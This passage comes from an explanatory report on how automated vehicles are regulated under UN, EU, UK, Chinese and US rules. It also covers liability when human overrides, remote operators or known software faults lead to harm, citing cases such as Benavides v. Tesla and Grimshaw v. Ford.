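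The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It applies only to systems at Level 3 and above, so it does not cover Tesla's supervised system.

The maker must show that its car is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", using a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring of cars on the road. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely on these more than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under a proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, no single way of comparing the car with a careful driver would be presumed better than the others. Some human overrides also count as a hazard under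 the rules. Makers must guard against foreseeable misuse, for instance by disabling the manual controls while the system is driving.

The EU already has more detailed rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The car must diagnose its own faults and stop safely if a failure prevents it from driving. Passengers must have a way to request a stop. A remote operator is optional and may not drive the car. When the car is stationary, the operator may confirm a manoeuvre it proposes or ask it to move itself at up to 6 km/h. Someone standing within 10 metres may drive it by remote control, also at up to 6 km/h. The regulation would not allow Tesla's practice of driving cars from a remote centre at up to 16 km/h.

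The duty to diagnose faults comes closest to requiring a safety layer. The regulation counts "unintended behaviour" as a malfunction, so an authority could argue that the car has to detect when its network plans to run a red light, even though the hardware works and the network hasn't failed in the ordinary sense. But the performance requirements don't call for separate software to do this.

Detailed rules can also produce the wrong result. After a crash, the car must aim to stop and then reach a safe resting place. Cruise's robotaxi did roughly that in 2023 when it stopped and then pulled over, dragging a woman underneath it. The regulation lets a car resume normal driving once its self-checks confirm that it is safe, but those checks are little help if the software hasn't detected that someone is trapped. Cruise's car would still have broken the general duty to put human life first.

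EU carmakers can register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year under the small-series scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The regulation requires tests in which a person overrides the car from inside and from outside. It lets the manufacturer decide how the car should respond to an override from inside, and the test checks that the car responds as the manufacturer declared.

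The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) counts a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" (quoted in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*). A car that needs a person to watch for its network's mistakes therefore doesn't meet the definition, however good its safety record.

The UK government published ten draft safety principles for consultation in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The transport secretary can't authorise any car until a final statement of the principles takes effect. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 9 September and that full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. Companies have been able to apply for permits to run automated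 passenger services since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

The first draft principle is that cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. Rule 129 of the Code lets a driver cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. So the plan to go around the stalled truck could be legal in Britain, unless a motorcycle is coming and the road isn't clear. A safety layer that never allowed the plan would be stricter than the law.

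China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 cars takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026). After that date, companies may not make, sell or import cars that fail it (Ian from GCEV, *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, 2026). The June draft did not require lidar, despite claims online. Assessors will examine a safety case and test the car, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). China's representative told the UN forum that the national rules would be more detailed than the UN template, so carmakers may have less freedom in China. However, published accounts don't mention a compulsory safety layer.

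### Recalls and state permits in the United States

American carmakers don't need federal approval to sell a car. They certify that it meets federal standards, and no standard in force covers how an automated system drives. Afterwards, NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect under the federal vehicle safety statute, even if the car meets every standard.

Overriding too little or too much can lead to a recall. Waymo recalled its software because cars drove past school buses, and Cruise did so after an investigation into sudden braking. The statute normally lets the maker choose whether to repair, replace or refund, so NHTSA can require a remedy without deciding whether it should be a new rule or a retrained network.

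Federal policy could soon change. The administration is drafting requirements for how automated cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It has also proposed no longer requiring a brake pedal in highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*), which could remove one way for a person to intervene.

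The SELF DRIVE Act would require makers to prepare a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive reported that makers would certify their own safety cases under the January draft. The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February, the last action that CongressDocket (2026) lists.

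A separate transport bill, BUILD America 250, has a section on automated commercial vehicles, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Congress still seemed to be working on the transport legislation in mid-November, when Wilson (2026) described a campaign against it in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

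For now, states do much of the regulating. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). They set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must report more about hard braking and immobilised cars, two common results of false overrides. The state can also limit a fleet's size, speed or area, or the weather it drives in. According to Inside Global Tech, police who see a violation have been able since 1 July to issue a notice that the company must answer within 72 hours.

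Training standards are sensible, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent a mistake like the wrong "No" about the school bus in Austin.

### Rules about outcomes and rules about design

A rule that a self-driving car must be "as safe as a careful driver" is about outcomes, because it sets how well the car must drive, while a rule that the car must have a monitor is about design. Given the same two cars, the first rule could allow only one of them and the second rule only the other.

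Suppose car A has an excellent network and no safety layer, and makes 0.8 dangerous errors per million hours. Car B has a worse network, and its safety layer lets through 1.45 dangerous errors per million hours. A rule requiring a safety layer would ban A and allow B, although A is safer. A limit of one dangerous error per million hours would allow A and ban B.

Nobody knows these rates before the cars go on sale. To show with 95% confidence that A meets the limit, its maker would need about 3 million hours of driving without a dangerous error. An inspector could confirm within days that B has a safety layer, but the layer might fail in the same situations as the network. A stricter design rule could require the layer to have separate sensors, at the risk of making today's hardware a legal requirement.

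The UK government's draft principles describe behaviour that an examiner can test, such as responding to hazards and adapting to the weather. The government considered a numerical target but decided against it because it expects early fleets to be too small to give statistically meaningful results, and because crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach to the draft principles, which would define a careful driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

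A car that only matches the average crash rate does not meet the careful-driver standard because, as *Automated vehicles* points out, average drivers include people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents wanted an even higher standard, but the government thought such a standard lacked an agreed definition and would delay the technology.

Testing behaviour also has a weakness, because an examination can include only so many situations. Waymo's cars stopped correctly for many of the school buses they later drove past, so an examiner who ended the test once the car had stopped would have approved them.

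Regulations that set outcomes favour Tesla and Wayve, because a company can meet them without hand-written rules if its car drives well enough. They also suit Waymo, which has the most driverless miles to offer as evidence. Requiring a monitor would favour Waymo, Nvidia and Mobileye, which have already built explicit checks.

A safety case requirement doesn't prescribe any particular component, but the maker has to explain why the network's rare mistakes won't hurt people, which is easier with a rule that an assessor can read. The requirement matters more when an approval authority judges the argument, because it can reject a weak one, while a company that certifies its own is unlikely to. Britain has left explainability out of its draft principles and intends to deal with it elsewhere. The omission should suit developers of end-to-end networks.

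### Who answers when an override causes harm?

With a supervised system, the driver is usually responsible, but the maker may share the blame. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a fatal 2019 crash, the driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver and one-third on Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a driver's override won't necessarily clear the maker, but it doesn't bind other courts, and the car did not have Tesla's later end-to-end network.

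Professional operators can face criminal charges. The operator in Uber's fatal 2018 crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although its engineers had designed the system to delay braking by one second.

If a remote worker gave a robotaxi a wrong answer and the car hit someone, the injured person would probably sue the company. American employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The company might argue that a contractor employed the worker, or that the car should have rejected the advice. No court appears to have decided such a case.

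The EU's rules would at least help investigators establish what happened. A fully automated car must record its requests to a remote operator, the operator's inputs and the start of any emergency manoeuvre. If it deliberately crosses a lane marking and a collision follows within 30 seconds, it must record the crossing too. After a crash beside the stalled truck, investigators could see whether the car had asked for help. But the rules don't specifically require the car to record every plan that a safety layer rejects.

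Britain has a simpler route for victims. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove whether the network, the safety layer or a remote worker made the mistake. The Act is already in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026). Courts have yet to test this route because no car has been authorised under the new system.

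The 2024 Act also protects a "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it, from prosecution for most of what the car does while driving itself. Someone who grabs the wheel no longer fits that definition and may be responsible for what happens next. A person who swerves to avoid a child, without realising the car was already braking, could be worse off legally than one who sat still. This legal risk might prevent some unnecessary overrides, but it could also discourage people from stepping in when the car is about to hit someone.

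### Leaving a known fault in place

Engineers sometimes find a fault, estimate the risk and decide to leave it until the next release. American negligence law allows some weighing of this kind. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing an injury that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If keeping the cars off certain streets would cost $60,000, the company should do it. If it would cost $300,000, leaving the fault in place for now may be reasonable. The burden should include any harm from additional false overrides.

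But a written estimate proves that the company knew about the danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire. Crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and managers had put off inexpensive fixes to save money. The court treated this as conscious disregard for safety. A self-driving company's records could help its defense if they show careful reasoning, temporary restrictions and a deadline for the repair, but they could be the strongest evidence against it if they show that managers accepted a serious risk of death to protect revenue.

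Once an American company decides in good faith that a defect affects safety, federal law requires it to report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and to provide a remedy. Failing to report it is a violation even if nobody gets hurt. A company that meets every federal standard can still be sued, because the vehicle safety statute preserves liability under common law.

If a patch doesn't adequately repair a vehicle within a reasonable time, the statute requires the maker to replace the vehicle or refund the buyer. That remedy matters little to a robotaxi company that owns its cars, which is more likely to face another recall or a restriction on its service.

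Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops injured people from using a repair made after the injury to prove that the earlier version was defective. This encourages companies to make repairs, but the rule doesn't cover those made before the injury. If a company patches a fault in November and the same fault injures someone in January, the injured person can use the patch to show that the company knew about the fault. An unsuccessful repair is probably still easier to defend than no repair, especially if the company tested it properly and restricted its cars in the meantime.

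The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will go further. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, and for failing to supply a necessary safety update while it controls the software. A court must also presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

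A company with readable checks could challenge that presumption by using its logs to show that the car detected the motorcycle and braked as soon as it could. A company with a single undivided network may find the presumption harder to rebut, even if its car drives just as well. No court has yet applied the directive to a self-driving car.
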